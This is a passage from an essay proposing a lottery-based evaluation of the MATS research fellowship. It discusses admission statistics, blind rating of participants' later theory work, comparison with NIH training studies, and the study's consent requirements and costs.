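| Received an offer | 126 | 36 |
| On the waitlist | 63 | 39 |
| Not ranked by any stream | 615 | 154 |

The 63 people on the waitlist are the natural comparison for fellows, because at least one stream had ranked each of them. But every stream makes its own ranking, so there is no single cut-off between the two groups. Being fifth choice in a popular stream may take more ability than being first choice in another. Researchers should therefore compare the last person each stream accepted with the first it left out, and average the differences across streams.

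MATS did use one cut-off for the whole Empirical track, applied to a composite score, to decide who reached the last stage. Comparing people just above and below it would be easy but not very informative. Only 17% of the Empirical applicants who reached that stage received an offer, and the share was probably lower among those near the cut-off. Even if a fellowship raised someone's chance of a research career by 30 percentage points, being just above the cut-off would raise it by only about five.

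A lottery would give a clearer answer. Mentors would first accept the applicants they were sure about. For the remaining places, they would name twice as many applicants as they could take, choosing people they would be about equally happy to supervise, and MATS would draw lots. Any trait the mentors had noticed but not written down would then be equally common, on average, among winners and losers.

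If MATS had filled half of the 36 Theory places this way, it would have had 18 winners and 18 losers. MATS could recruit five cohorts of that size in less than two years, which would provide 90 of each. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 21 percentage points in the share who later did good theoretical work. The real numbers would be smaller, because some of the 36 probably joined empirical streams.

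MATS would probably lose little by choosing among its best applicants by lottery, since its own analysis found that ranking them precisely is mostly guesswork. Mentors who disagree could write down whom they would have picked. Researchers could later check whether the mentors' favorites did better than the other lottery winners, so the lottery would test the mentors' judgement as well as the program.

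Researchers would have to analyze everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, even though some winners would turn down their places and some losers would get in from the waitlist or in the next cohort. Moving those people to the other group would undo the randomization, because people who apply again are likely to be unusually persistent.

The lottery would show what the program does for borderline applicants, but not how well mentors choose whom to reject. To learn that, researchers would also have to trace the 154 Theory applicants whom no stream ranked. None of them attended that summer, so differences among them in later work can't be due to that cohort's training. If the mentor of the trust stream is right to multiply philosophical skill by mathematical skill, rejected applicants who are good at both should later do better theory than those who excel at only one. Few rejected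 applicants may be good at both, and mentors presumably had other reasons for turning them down, so MATS should record those reasons too.

### Rating the work blind

Two to five years after the draw, experienced theorists would rate the participants' writing without being told who had won. Each participant would submit up to three pieces, and staff would remove names, acknowledgements and references to MATS. Judges would report any author they recognised, so that researchers could check whether recognition had affected the ratings. A piece's topic could still reveal that its author had won a place, since someone who spent a summer with Demski may well write about trust. Judges who work on other agendas should at least be less inclined to reward a fellow for sounding like a particular mentor.

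Simply averaging the ratings would be a mistake. Ten of 20 winners might still be doing theory, with an average rating of 6, compared with only five of 20 losers, with an average of 7, because only the strongest kept going without help. The averages would make the program look harmful, although it had kept twice as many people in theory. It would be better to set a standard in advance, such as one piece that two judges consider useful to other researchers, and count how many of the 20 people in each group met it. Anyone who had left the field or written nothing would count as not meeting it.

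### Losers who join other programs

Many of the doctors whom the NIH turned away trained in research elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 218 non-attendees who had started their careers straight after their hospital training, and who were therefore least likely to have trained in research. The program's apparent effect was no smaller, so they concluded that the study measured the benefit of training at the NIH over research training elsewhere, rather than over no research training.

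Theorists who lost the MATS draw could apply to PIBBSS, Iliad or Dovetail. If a fellowship raised the chance of a theory career by 20 percentage points, and 40% of those who lost the draw got equally good help elsewhere, the study would find an effect of only 12 points. That figure would help someone decide whether MATS needs more places while the other programs exist, but a funder who took it as the value of theory fellowships in general would underestimate them. Applicants who lost the draw and joined other programs might also take places from people outside the study, whose careers it would not measure.

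### Consent, cost and the case against

Applicants would have to agree to the lottery and the follow-up when they applied, and they would need a clear promise that refusing would not hurt their chances. Ethics boards exempted both cancer surveys from full review, but they might look more closely at a study that allocates places by chance. To protect respondents' privacy, Sherrer and colleagues withheld figures based on ten or fewer people. With 18 applicants losing the lottery in each cohort, that rule would hide most of the results until several cohorts had finished.

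Money would be a smaller problem. If staff spent an hour tracing each of the 229 Theory applicants who reached the last stage, and two judges each spent three hours on the work of each of the 75 applicants whom streams had ranked, a cohort would take about 680 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $68,000, or roughly 3% of what 126 fellows would receive in stipends at the January 2027 rate. The judges' time would be harder to find, because they would need 450 of those hours, or more than 11 working weeks, and programs need the same people as mentors.

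Organisers could reasonably decide that those weeks would be better used for mentoring. A study that began in 2027 would not produce useful results until about 2030, when AI may be doing much of the work that today's theorists are learning to do. The lottery would include only borderline applicants, but most of a program's impact may come from a few outstanding people whom every mentor wanted. If the study found no effect, the organisers still wouldn't know whether to change the mentors, the length of the program or the kind of person they admit.

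Keeping records on rejected applicants costs very little. Researchers had thought that the NIH's index cards for rejected applicants were destroyed, until the archivist Barbara Harkins found boxes of them at the National Archives in 2015. Without the cards, Azoulay and colleagues would have had no comparison group, and without interview notes they still can't tell how much the interviewers noticed. MATS can wait several years before deciding whether to pay for judges, but it needs to ask applicants, when they apply, for permission to follow them. It also needs to save their written answers, the mentors' rankings and the reasons for each rejection while it still has them.
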